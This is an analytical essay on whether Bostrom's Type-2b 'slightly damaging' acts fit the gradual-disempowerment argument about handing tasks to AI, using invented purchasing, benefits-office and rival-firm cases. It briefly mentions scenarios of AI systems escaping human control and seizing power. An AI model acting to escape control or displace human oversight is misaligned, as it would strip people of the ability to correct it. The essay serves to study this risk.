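# Locally beneficial delegation to AI and the assumption that each act does slight harm

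## Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability and the argument from gradual disempowerment

A Type-2b vulnerability is a situation in which very many people or organisations each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage devastates civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the category in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), using a harsher version of climate change as his example. Gradual disempowerment is a newer hypothesis that humans could lose influence over their economy, culture and state step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace them, without any sudden takeover.

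In both Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability and gradual disempowerment, nobody intends the disaster, and ordinary motives such as saving money or time bring it about. But Bostrom calls each act slightly damaging, while the steps towards gradual disempowerment mostly look like improvements. For example, it is hard to see what is damaging about a company letting software do its ordering because the software is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.

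In this section, a *handoff* is a decision by a person, firm or state to let an AI system do a task or make a decision that humans used to handle. The *maker* is whoever decides on the handoff. The first question is whether handoffs fit Bostrom's Type-2b category, which he built out of harmful acts. If they do not, the second is whether the category or the worry about AI has to change.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

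Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact of history. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. He argues that no ban on physics or confiscation of glass would have held for long, and that nihilists, extortionists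 and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom states it more exactly as the claim that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization gets far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets a numerical minimum for devastation, well short of human extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

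The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. First, states cannot monitor and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even ones that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavour. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, especially where states see vital security interests at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of perceived self-interest, for money, power, status, comfort or convenience, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. Handoffs to AI don't require the apocalyptic residual, because a wish for lower costs and shorter queues is enough to motivate firms and governments,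 and no world body is ready to stop them.

Bostrom also uses the word "technology" broadly, counting institutional designs, organisational techniques and ideologies as possible black balls. So a new way of running a purchasing department could in principle be one.

He sorts the vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization with it.
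- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors are able to do civilization-devastating harm and face incentives to do it, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first came through nearly unscathed.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a very large number of actors, each insignificant alone, have incentives to contribute a little to a problem that becomes devastating in total.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discovery leads by default to devastation through bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter.

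Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability requires a level of technology at which, so long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts, "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", with the result that "the combined effect of those actions is civilizational devastation". The whole difficulty depends on the meaning of "slightly damaging", which could be damage on balance, damage to other people, or only a contribution to damage that comes later. *Harm-per-act assumption* is a useful name for this part of the definition, whichever reading is right.

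### Worse global warming

Bostrom illustrates the Type-2b vulnerability with a more severe version of global warming. In forecasts he considered typical, average temperature would rise by 3 to 4.5 °C between 2000 and 2100 without significant action to cut emissions. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, in which people would have faced a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of 3.

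He then adds other ways the world could have been less lucky. Fossil fuels could have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, which would have encouraged people to burn more. Clean energy could have been more expensive and technically more difficult. Greenhouse gases could have built up at first with little effect that anyone would notice or mind, before temperatures shot up. For this to threaten civilization as a whole, one may also have to suppose that geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention to cool the planet, does not work.

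In this scenario, nobody can wreck the climate alone, and nobody needs bad motives. People drive to work and cut down trees. Bostrom points out that there would be no problem if only a small fraction of those able to do these things did them. The problem arises because the incentives appeal to nearly everyone, so many people act on them. With a Type-1 danger, by contrast, a rare exception can cause disaster even if almost everyone else behaves well.

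In the story, each tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little, so a driver who gave up the car would leave the world very slightly cooler. The assumption that each act does slight harm therefore seems to hold here. It seems a bit less secure in the variant with a quiet first phase, where a neighbour could not have recognised an early driver's actions as harmful at the time.

### Losing influence without a takeover

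In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued that even an incremental increase in AI capabilities, with no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, poses a substantial risk that humans end up disempowered. The version of their paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe describe a faster process, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power.

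*Gradual Disempowerment* considers the objection that disruptive technology has usually made people better off. It accepts that this is true, but argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because none of them could thrive without human participation. The reasoning is easy to fill in. A factory that needs welders has to pay them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep many of them on its side, since they can refuse to pay, file or fight. A song or a belief spreads only if people find something in it. Laws and elections help too, but on this view they have always relied on this need for human participation.

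AI removes institutions' dependence on people. Kulveit and co-authors expect machines to become more competitive than humans in almost every role in society, including economic labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. An institution that can grow without people has less reason to look after them. The losses also reinforce one another, because societal systems are interconnected. Workers who no longer have any economic influence may turn to the state for protection, but the state will need their taxes and labour less than it did.

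Competition drives this process, which requires neither a conspiracy among AI systems nor a sudden jump in what they can do. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes an earlier scenario in which competing tech companies develop "management assistant" software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows, communications and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let the software run their staff directly, and even resolve some conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes chief executives. Companies that hold back begin to fall behind, which puts them under strong pressure to adopt it too.

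David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offered a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but a giant new source of wealth emerged and they mostly had no part in it. Kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads with little freedom to act. The parallel is good evidence that ownership and foresight may not be enough to keep a group in charge, but weaker evidence about how bad the loss would be, since aristocrats lost their place to other humans and many of them went on living rather well.

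Some doubt the argument because owners of capital might stay human, stay aware of what their AI systems do and remain able to redirect them, and politicians might keep the same control over the state's systems. While that lasts, many of the feared feedback loops look less likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the whole class of gradual scenarios and examines two closely, Kulveit's and one by Kasirzadeh from the same year. It credits them with contributions but finds omissions, many of which come from too little detail about the domains that these scenarios add to older, more technological accounts. Asking for that detail seems fair when a theory is about whole societies, but the criticism bears mainly on how likely the outcome is. The comparison with Type-2b requires only that the outcome could happen and that handoffs would produce it.

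### A purchasing department and a benefits office

Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. In the first, which is economic, a pump manufacturer employs ten buyers to choose suppliers and place orders, at a total cost of 800,000 dollars a year. An AI system can do the same work for 200,000 dollars. It also orders more accurately, so the factory scraps 100,000 dollars less in surplus parts each year. The firm hands the work over and gains 700,000 dollars a year.

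The second case is political. A ministry decides 100,000 applications for disability benefit a year. Applicants wait twelve weeks for an answer, and officials get one decision in ten wrong. An AI system answers within a day and gets one in twenty wrong, which means 5,000 fewer wrong decisions a year. The ministry installs it and keeps a few officials to sign the results, but their signatures may provide little control. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that a person who quickly endorses whatever the machine generates does not give meaningful human control. To have that control, an official would need the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. So the ministry's decision counts as a handoff even though officials sign every letter.

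In both cases, delegation removes a little of the dependence that Kulveit and co-authors describe. The firm no longer needs ten people who could quit, strike or refuse to deal with a crooked supplier, and the ministry no longer needs officials who might balk at a cruel rule. Each loss is tiny compared with the gain and would not appear in anyone's accounts.

The gain is also real. *The social consequences of AI delegation* lists serious risks but rejects the conclusion that delegation to AI is necessarily harmful. AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and offer support where human professionals are unavailable or too expensive.

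### Harmful acts and useful ones

An act can benefit the person who does it and still harm everyone else. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, for example, drivers gain from driving, which is why they drive. The benefit a person gets from handing a task to an AI therefore doesn't conflict with Bostrom's assumption that each act does slight harm, nor does it show whether the handoff harms others.

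The puzzle becomes serious once we count the effects on everyone. Suppose the ten buyers find other work at the same pay. Suppose also that the benefits system is free of a fault that *The social consequences of AI delegation* attributes to large language models, namely preferences about good outcomes that come from training and corporate design and that no user chose. Claimants, customers, taxpayers and the makers are then all at least as well off as before. Removing either handoff while leaving everything else the same would make the world slightly worse, so the harm-per-act assumption is false of both. Yet if Kulveit and co-authors are right, enough handoffs like these leave humans without influence over the economy and the state they live in.

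If the effects of separate handoffs to AI are added together, handoffs that are each beneficial seem unable to cause a net loss. A billion drivers who each do a thousand dollars' worth of net damage cost the world a trillion dollars, and by the same arithmetic, ten million handoffs that each leave the world a hundred dollars better off produce a gain of a billion. So either the effects of handoffs don't simply add up, or the hundred-dollar figure omits some effects, or the fear of gradual disempowerment is mistaken.

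The case does not obviously fit any of the other three types. Type-1 requires an apocalyptic residual, which is absent here, and Type-2a is ruled out because no single purchasing department could cause devastation. The case might fit Type-0, but only if the makers would have gone ahead even with good coordination. Bostrom presents the four as types that one can identify, which is a weaker claim than saying the list is complete. A phrase in his abstract is also closer to the AI case than his definition is. He worries there about "some economically advantageous process" with "disastrous negative global externalities". A negative externality is a loss that an act imposes on others and that the person acting does not bear. The phrase allows for a process that is useful at every step, but it still requires that somebody bear a loss, and in the two cases as just described it is not clear who does.

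Whether each act does slight harm matters for policy. Bostrom considers four ways of stabilising a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He notes that how the semi-anarchic default condition would have to change depends on the particular vulnerability. A government that limits slightly damaging acts can easily justify doing so, since the public gains a little from each act it prevents. But a government that forbade the ministry's system would have to explain to 5,000 people a year why they must put up with a wrong decision that it could have avoided. It might have a good reason, but it could not tell them that each of their cases does slight harm to everyone else.

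No published work appears to have compared the Type-2b definition with the argument from gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Bostrom (2014) among the conventional theorists of sudden takeover. The closest link is *Which Future?*, a talk by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) that applies the vulnerable world hypothesis to artificial superintelligence. He fears above all that superintelligence will speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive technologies that would end humanity, and he treats the loss of control over a superintelligence as a special case of the same danger. He would also rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true, because the answer changes with technology and the institutions that guide it. This point applies well to handoffs to AI, which change the institutions themselves. However, his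 main worry is destructive power that is inexpensive and easy to get, which is much closer to Type-1 than to delegation such as a ministry using AI to shorten its queues.

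## What makes an act "slightly damaging"

Suppose a commuter saves ten dollars by driving to work, and the exhaust costs other people four dollars. The drive damages other people but produces a net gain of six dollars for the world as a whole. Bostrom never explains which of these facts determines whether an act is "slightly damaging". The phrase has at least four possible meanings, and delegating a task to AI can be slightly damaging in one sense but not in the others.

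Let *g* be the gain to the person who acts and *L* the total loss to everyone else, both measured against a world in which that person refrains and everyone else behaves the same. *L* is negative if the others gain overall. A positive *L* is called an *external cost*, or negative externality. The *marginal effect* of an act is the difference it makes to total welfare given what everyone else does, which equals *g* − *L*.

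- Harm to others: *L* is small but greater than zero.
- Net harm: *L* is greater than *g*, so the marginal effect is slightly negative.
- Contribution: the act slightly raises some quantity that becomes disastrous at a high enough level. *L* may be positive, zero or negative.
- Expected harm: nobody knows how many others will act, but the average of *L* over the possibilities, weighted by their probability, is slightly above zero.

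The commuter's drive is a harm to others but not a net harm. If the exhaust cost other people fifteen dollars, the drive would also be a net harm. It is a contribution in either case, because it adds carbon dioxide to the air.

"Others" has to mean other people taken together. If a loss to any one party were enough, almost every useful act would be slightly damaging. The pump manufacturer that scraps fewer surplus parts, for example, presumably also buys fewer, so its suppliers lose some business.

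### Better off without it

Harm to others and net harm both rest on the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) formalizes this by counting an event as overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. The closest such world is the one most similar to ours.

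Hanna distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is roughly harm in some respect. A claimant who gets an answer from an AI system within a day, but no longer has an official to plead with, may suffer a pro tanto harm and still be better off overall. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections to that account, including that it makes it hard to see how we could harm someone while benefiting them. The distinction seems useful for handoffs because it lets us count a real loss even when the person gains more than they lose.

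The account also deals with one person at a time, so *L* has to be added up across people. In the benefits office, the AI system still gets 5,000 cases a year wrong, half as many as the officials did. Officials may have judged some of those 5,000 cases correctly, and the system harms those applicants because they would have been better off without it. But more applicants gain than lose, so if the errors are about equally serious, *L* is negative. The handoff is then neither a harm to others nor a net harm, even though some applicants have a real complaint.

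More awkwardly, the account can count preventing a benefit as a harm. In a case Hanna takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. If Batman would otherwise have handed them over, the account implies that his change of mind harms Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. Hanna accepts the implication. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by stopping the gift, and does so only through Batman's change of mind. By the same reasoning, a regulator who persuades the ministry to cancel its system just before launch harms the claimants who would have received a correct decision. Anyone who wants to restrict handoffs because harm is bad would have to count that harm too.

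Hanna mentions that one could avoid such results by counting an event as harmful only if it makes a person worse off by at least a certain amount. This may work for the golf clubs, but it would not work for a Type-2b vulnerability. Spread over eight billion people, the commuter's four dollars come to less than a billionth of a dollar each. Under any meaningful minimum, no commuter would harm anybody, however much the planet warmed. The harm-per-act assumption therefore needs an account of harm without a minimum.

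The question of what would have happened otherwise may also have no definite answer. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) presents a paper by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, who argues that counterfactual accounts are dominant but get most standard cases wrong. In most such cases, he thinks, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The only solution they see is a theory that lets us ignore atypical scenarios.

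Expected harm seems less affected by this problem because it averages over the ways things might have gone instead of picking one. A climate scientist can estimate the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, even though nobody can say what the weather in 2060 would be without one particular car trip in 2026.

### What Bostrom's examples have in common

The Type-2b category includes private gain, since Bostrom names money, status and convenience as incentives. He imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income but destroys civilization if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people, which would fit with how little most people give to global charity. But he allows that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a global evil than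 to promote a global good.

Bostrom then asks what would happen if people became much more altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 per cent of their income to tempt them instead of 1 per cent. This would prevent calamity only where the private gain was between those two figures. Firms adopt AI systems for much larger savings than that. The pump manufacturer cut the cost of its purchasing department by three quarters, but the size of that saving doesn't exclude its handoff from the category.

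The savings example gives some support to reading "damaging" as harm to others, since Bostrom calls the action antisocial and its cost a negative externality. He does not compare one person's saving with the damage from that person's act, as the net-harm reading would require. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a case where this comparison is easy because one person's act harms one victim, and its effect does not have to be separated from those of billions of other acts. A factory owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. The owner's profit is a good result, but the girl's death outweighs it, so a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can condemn what he did.

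Kagan considers dividing the total harm by the number of acts, and calls this creative bookkeeping. If everyone together does more harm than good, each person's equal share of the harm is also greater than their share of the good. In Bostrom's savings example, the shares of harm would be far too large to count as slight damage. One of his measures of devastation is a fall in world output of more than half for more than a decade, a loss of at least five years' output. Divided among half the world's people, that is ten years of average income each, and each person would do that much harm to save perhaps 1 per cent of their income.

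Kagan rejects the method because a person's share of the group's results has no particular connection with what that person's act changed. Bostrom similarly writes that one actor who unilaterally decides to be more careful "would do basically nothing" about a Type-2b vulnerability. His remark is equally consistent with each act doing very slight harm and with it doing none.

The text better supports the contribution reading. Just before the formal definition, Bostrom writes that each actor has an incentive to take some action that "contributes slightly to what cumulatively becomes a civilization-devastating problem". In the definition, he calls the same actions "slightly damaging", so he seems to have treated the two phrases as equivalent. He is looser still in the abstract, where he attributes the externalities to an economically advantageous process as a whole and not to each use of it.

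However, an act might contribute to a disaster without making anyone worse off. Kagan describes a factory with a chimney so tall that the wind scatters its toxins over a wide area, and no one breathes in more than a single molecule from that factory. One molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health, but there are thousands of such factories, and many people take in enough to fall ill. Each owner's pollution seems to hurt nobody, though Kagan thinks each act does make a difference. Whether he is right depends on how thresholds work, but this does not matter on the contribution reading, because every factory adds toxin to the air.

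A drive can still do harm in Bostrom's variant of global warming, where the gases at first build up "without much observable or detrimental effect". The word "much" leaves room for a little damage during this quiet phase. The counterfactual account also has no time limit, so if the gas from a drive stays in the air and people decades later would have been better off without it, the drive harmed them. The quiet phase therefore rules out only the idea that the damage has to appear at the time of the act.

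Bostrom describes a similar delay in an endnote on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-depleting industrial chemicals that are also potent greenhouse gases. He admits that his story of a hypersensitive climate is rather remote from reality. The air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, against about 410 when he wrote, so a climate that sensitive would probably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. Because CFCs do not occur in significant quantities in nature, he suggests imagining that they had been useful to industry on a far greater scale, "but with dramatic delayed cumulative effects on global climate".

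This is probably his closest example to handoffs. Firms adopt something because it works, and the harm comes late and all at once. But each kilogram of CFCs would presumably still have warmed the planet a little eventually, so the assumption that each act does slight harm could hold if we count later effects. This is much less obvious for a purchasing system.

One of Bostrom's Type-2b cases, "runaway mob", hardly fits the word "slightly". In it, a mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and becomes more formidable as it grows. Killing people is not slight damage, but each new member adds only slightly to the mob's size. This again suggests that Bostrom had contribution in mind, or that he did not mean the definition to be applied very strictly.

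Bostrom comes near the idea of expected harm in another endnote, where he describes a risk-taker who gains profit or prestige "while generating a global risk externality". The note is about caution in general, not Type-2b alone, but it does treat a risk imposed on others as a kind of external cost. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism, argues that where no single contribution seems to make a difference, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes. The expected harm of each contribution is much the same in both cases, just as a certain loss of one dollar has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars. If the post is right, an act with no visible effect can still be slightly damaging in expectation when nobody knows in advance which acts will matter.

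On the whole, harm to others fits the word "damaging" best, and expected harm is a sensible refinement of it. Contribution fits the full range of Bostrom's examples, and net harm has the least support in what he wrote. He had little reason to choose, because if global warming is severe enough, emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide plausibly meets all four descriptions. The ministry's benefits system, though, may meet only one.

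### A quantity that handoffs could raise

An obvious objection is that the contribution reading is too loose, because almost any act contributes to something. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, points out that a bad outcome always has several causes. Her example is a terrorist who blows up a university class. An administrator assigned the room, a lecturer directed the students to it and the students went. Each of them contributed to the deaths, but the terrorist was clearly the one responsible. If contributing to a disaster were enough to make an act slightly damaging, assigning the room would count as slightly damaging.

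One could reply that taking part in a harmful practice is objectionable in itself, whatever one's own act adds to the harm. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, examines an approach of this kind by Wieland and van Oeveren. She argues that such considerations can build on a core instrumental solution, which explains how a person's act matters to the outcome, but can't come before it. That seems right for Type-2b vulnerabilities, since Bostrom is worried about devastation rather than individual complicity.

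A better reply is to require that the acts all raise one identifiable quantity on which the disaster depends. Kahn calls this quantity the "underlying variable" in discussing a case that began with the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand people each turn a dial that very slightly increases the electric current running through a victim. No single turn perceptibly changes the pain, but all of them together cause a great deal of it. The underlying variable in this case is the current, and in global warming it is the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. The administrator's booking of a lecture hall raises no such quantity, because no number of bookings would kill anyone unless someone also brought a bomb.

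The reply also allows for acts that do some good when they happen. Kahn's example is a seminar whose discussion suffers if the group is too small or too large. The eighth student may improve the discussion while bringing the group closer to the size at which discussion breaks down. On the contribution reading, that student has added to the problem without harming anyone.

For handoffs, the quantity has to come from Kulveit and his co-authors' argument about how institutions depend on people. A natural candidate is *the share of society's necessary work that would carry on if people refused to do it*. This work includes producing food and goods, collecting taxes, running public offices and keeping order. On their argument, human influence shrinks as this share rises.

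Both invented handoffs seem to raise it. The pump manufacturer's orders would now continue during a walkout. The ministry's case is less clear, because the officials who sign the letters could in principle refuse. But the ministry could stop requiring signatures far more easily than it could once have replaced the people who decided the claims.

This share is measured across a whole society, not a single firm, so the test is stricter than it looks. If the ten buyers then work at a hospital that cannot run without them, the share may hardly change, and the firm's handoff contributes little or nothing. Much past automation probably worked like this. The officials' case is different, because a new job at the same hospital would not give them back the power to resist a cruel rule about disability benefit.

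One quantity may also not be enough. Kahn describes compound cases, in which harm occurs only when enough factors of several different kinds come together. She takes an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who traced the risk of homelessness among working-class single mothers in American cities to government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, common attitudes and the choices of businesses and consumers. Gradual disempowerment might also be a compound case, since it involves the economy, the state and culture, and losing influence over one may matter much less if people keep influence over the others.

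Scientists can express a tonne of methane as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a similar rate for comparing a replaced buyer with a replaced benefits official. The share of work that would survive a refusal is therefore only a rough measure, and two people who agree on every fact of a handoff could still disagree about how much it contributes.

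## Who gains from a handoff, and compared with what

People often call handoffs "locally beneficial", a phrase about as vague as "slightly damaging". It leaves open who benefits and compared with what, and whoever calls a handoff beneficial may be wrong.

In its weakest sense, the phrase means only that the maker gains. For example, the pump manufacturer gains 700,000 dollars a year by replacing its ten buyers, whatever happens to them afterwards. A stronger sense is that everyone directly involved gains, including staff, customers and suppliers. The strongest is that everyone gains once we count all the handoff's effects, however distant. Almost no handoff would literally meet that standard, because nearly any change leaves somebody worse off. So *gain to everyone* here means that the maker gains and that other people, taken together, gain too.

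Suppose the ten buyers find new jobs that pay 15,000 dollars a year less, so the firm gains and its former staff lose. If the firm then agrees to pay each of them 20,000 dollars a year, it keeps 500,000 dollars of its gain and each buyer is 5,000 dollars a year better off, so everyone directly involved may be content. But the buyers have taken jobs that other people would have had. If those people lose 80,000 dollars a year between them, while the buyers gain only 50,000, the handoff leaves everyone other than the firm 30,000 dollars a year worse off in total.

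The manufacturer can gain control as well as money from a handoff. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition the manufacturer gains control, because it gets the parts it wants more reliably. But the paper also treats control as relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can gain it while another loses it. A director who no longer chooses suppliers may still decide what the factory makes. So a firm could truthfully report that AI had given it more control over its business, and this would be no evidence of whether its workers, let alone humanity, had gained or lost control.

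### Why firms and states adopt AI

Kulveit and his co-authors rest their argument mainly on gains to whoever makes the handoff. They expect competition to push firms into giving AI systems more authority, since a firm that insists on close human supervision would make slower and worse decisions than its rivals. They also point to scalability, because a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Investors therefore have reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

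Competition here covers more than profit. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Duvenaud argued that people would give up important roles even if everybody in the civilization loved humans and wanted to empower them. Once machines operate better than surgeons, a hospital that puts a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible. The hospital and the patient both gain from handing the operation to a machine, though the surgeon may not.

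The paper describes three incentives for states: geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency and control. They differ in who benefits. A state that automates its army or its economy faster gains an advantage over other states, and much of that advantage is their loss. Administrative efficiency motivates the ministry with the benefits system, and applicants share in the gain. Control is the least likely to benefit everyone, since a government that can watch and manage its population with fewer people gains partly at the population's expense.

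In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a reason why governments might come to want more control than they do now. He suggested that states can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had a great deal of free time, he thinks, a state that allowed protest as effective as today's would collapse. A government in that position might gain from an AI system that breaks up protests early, but the protesters would lose, and the harm to them would be obvious without considering cumulative effects.

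The examples in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem for people choosing careers, are also mostly gains to whoever makes the handoff. A financial firm deploys trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Their success encourages competitors to follow. But an election has a fixed number of winners, so if one candidate wins because of a better AI adviser, another loses for the same reason. When both have advisers, the advantage may disappear. Voters might still gain from better-informed candidates, but that is a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

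None of these incentives requires handoffs to be good for everyone. Handoffs made for administrative efficiency or scalability could still be, since a ministry may serve the public better and a firm may pass on its savings. But for the paper's argument, it is enough that the people who decide want the result.

### Is each step supposed to be beneficial?

The claim that every step is beneficial seems to come from commentators rather than from Kulveit and his co-authors. The abstract of *Position* describes the risk as an incremental erosion of human influence, which describes what people lose. The account of incentives doesn't require other people to gain from each handoff.

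Paraphrases of the argument vary in strength. Chin and colleagues describe an accumulation of local delegations that are often rational. This is careful, because the drivers in Bostrom's example are rational too. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Gradual Disempowerment* goes much further. It credits the paper with the idea that humanity gives up authority in steps that are each "locally beneficial", and adds that the marginal consequences of each step towards government by AI are positive. If "marginal consequences" includes the effects on everybody, this is a claim about total welfare, which is much stronger than the claim that ministries want to save money.

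Similar arguments elsewhere also don't claim that each handoff benefits everyone it affects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) suggests that individual decisions to delegate could be reasonable while their combined effects weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each justified by the time or money it saves. A reasonable decision can still harm other people, and an apparently sensible one may not even benefit the person who makes it.

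In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter writing as one of its authors put the claim in terms of collective action problems, in which each party has reason to act in a way that leaves them all worse off. The commenter argued that personal AI representatives, even fully aligned ones, would not necessarily solve such problems in people's favour, but was not certain of this. In the usual examples, such as overfishing, each act imposes a loss on others. If the authors had such cases in mind, their argument is closer to Bostrom's slightly damaging acts than the phrase "locally beneficial" suggests.

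The puzzle about the benefits office remains, because a handoff could still benefit everyone whether or not the paper depends on such cases. But someone who uses the strong version to summarize Kulveit and his co-authors attributes to them a premise their argument doesn't need.

### Gains that exist only on paper

Kulveit and his co-authors write that "perceived value" drives adoption. People act on the gains they expect, which may differ from the gains they get.

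Suppose the pump manufacturer's buyers also knew which supplier would rush an order at the weekend and which one was about to go bankrupt, and that this knowledge saved the firm 750,000 dollars a year without appearing in its accounts. By replacing the buyers, the firm has lost 50,000 dollars a year, while its managers believe it has gained 700,000. If nobody else gains or loses, *L* is zero and the marginal effect is a loss of 50,000. The handoff is then a net harm but not a harm to others, since the firm bears the whole loss. Costs that reach the firm only years later could produce the same error.

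Firms have some protection against such mistakes. A manufacturer that loses money on its ordering system will probably notice eventually, or lose business to a rival that kept its human buyers. This protection is weaker if every firm makes the same mistake at once, because no rival with human buyers is left for comparison. It is also weaker for a ministry, which usually has no rivals.

It may also measure the wrong thing. The ministry might count a decision as wrong only when an applicant appeals and wins. If people then appeal less often because there is no longer an official to argue with, the recorded error rate will fall even if the decisions are no better. The original example stipulates 5,000 fewer wrong decisions a year, but an actual ministry would have to find out whether its decisions had improved. The 80,000 Hours profile warns of a similar problem, that AI systems may advance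 measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

Duvenaud's interview contains examples of both real and doubtful gains. He expects politicians who use AI in their everyday work to become more effective, and voters to feel better represented, "in the short run at least". A voter can feel better represented without being so, although he does think machine advisers could make parties and representation work better in many ways. His other example, short clickbait videos, is easier to judge because such videos already exist. Producers know what they are making, but they lose views if they switch to long educational programmes, so they do gain from clickbait. Viewers may benefit only while they are watching, and may regret the time they spend.

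Some gains are imaginary, but that hardly matters for Bostrom's category, which requires that many actors face incentives. An expected saving tempts a manager as much as a real one. But the puzzle about useful acts depends on actual gains. If most handoffs left the people who made them worse off, it would be much less surprising that a great many of them did damage.

### Two firms and three comparisons

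Whether a company gains from a handoff depends on what the result is compared with. For example, two rival pump manufacturers, Ash and Birch, might each make a profit of $10 million a year while both employ human buyers. If only one hands its purchasing to AI, it can cut prices and win customers, so it makes $12 million and its rival makes $5 million. If both do it, neither has an advantage, prices stay low and each makes $7 million. The table gives Ash's profit first, in millions of dollars a year.

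| | Birch keeps its buyers | Birch hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps its buyers | 10 and 10 | 5 and 12 |
| Ash hands off | 12 and 5 | 7 and 7 |

Ash gains 2 million by handing off if Birch keeps its buyers, because it makes 12 million instead of 10. It also gains 2 million if Birch has already handed off, because it makes 7 million instead of 5. Birch faces the same figures, so both hand off, and each ends up 3 million below where it started, although neither has miscalculated. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar result for many firms, where a firm that holds back still loses revenue because its rivals automate.

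Each firm earned more by handing off than it would have if it alone had held back, which is why such a process can be described as a series of beneficial steps. It can also be called a trap, because the two handoffs together left both firms worse off than if both had held back.

The order of events can hide this. If Ash moves first, its profit rises from 10 to 12 million, which looks like progress. Birch's profit falls to 5 million, then recovers to 7 million when it follows. Birch is 2 million better off for having handed off, but only because Ash's handoff had already cost it 5 million. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors who do, and how keeping up takes still more AI once AI-managed operations set the pace. Much of what later adopters count as gain may be a partial recovery of what they lost when others handed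 off first.

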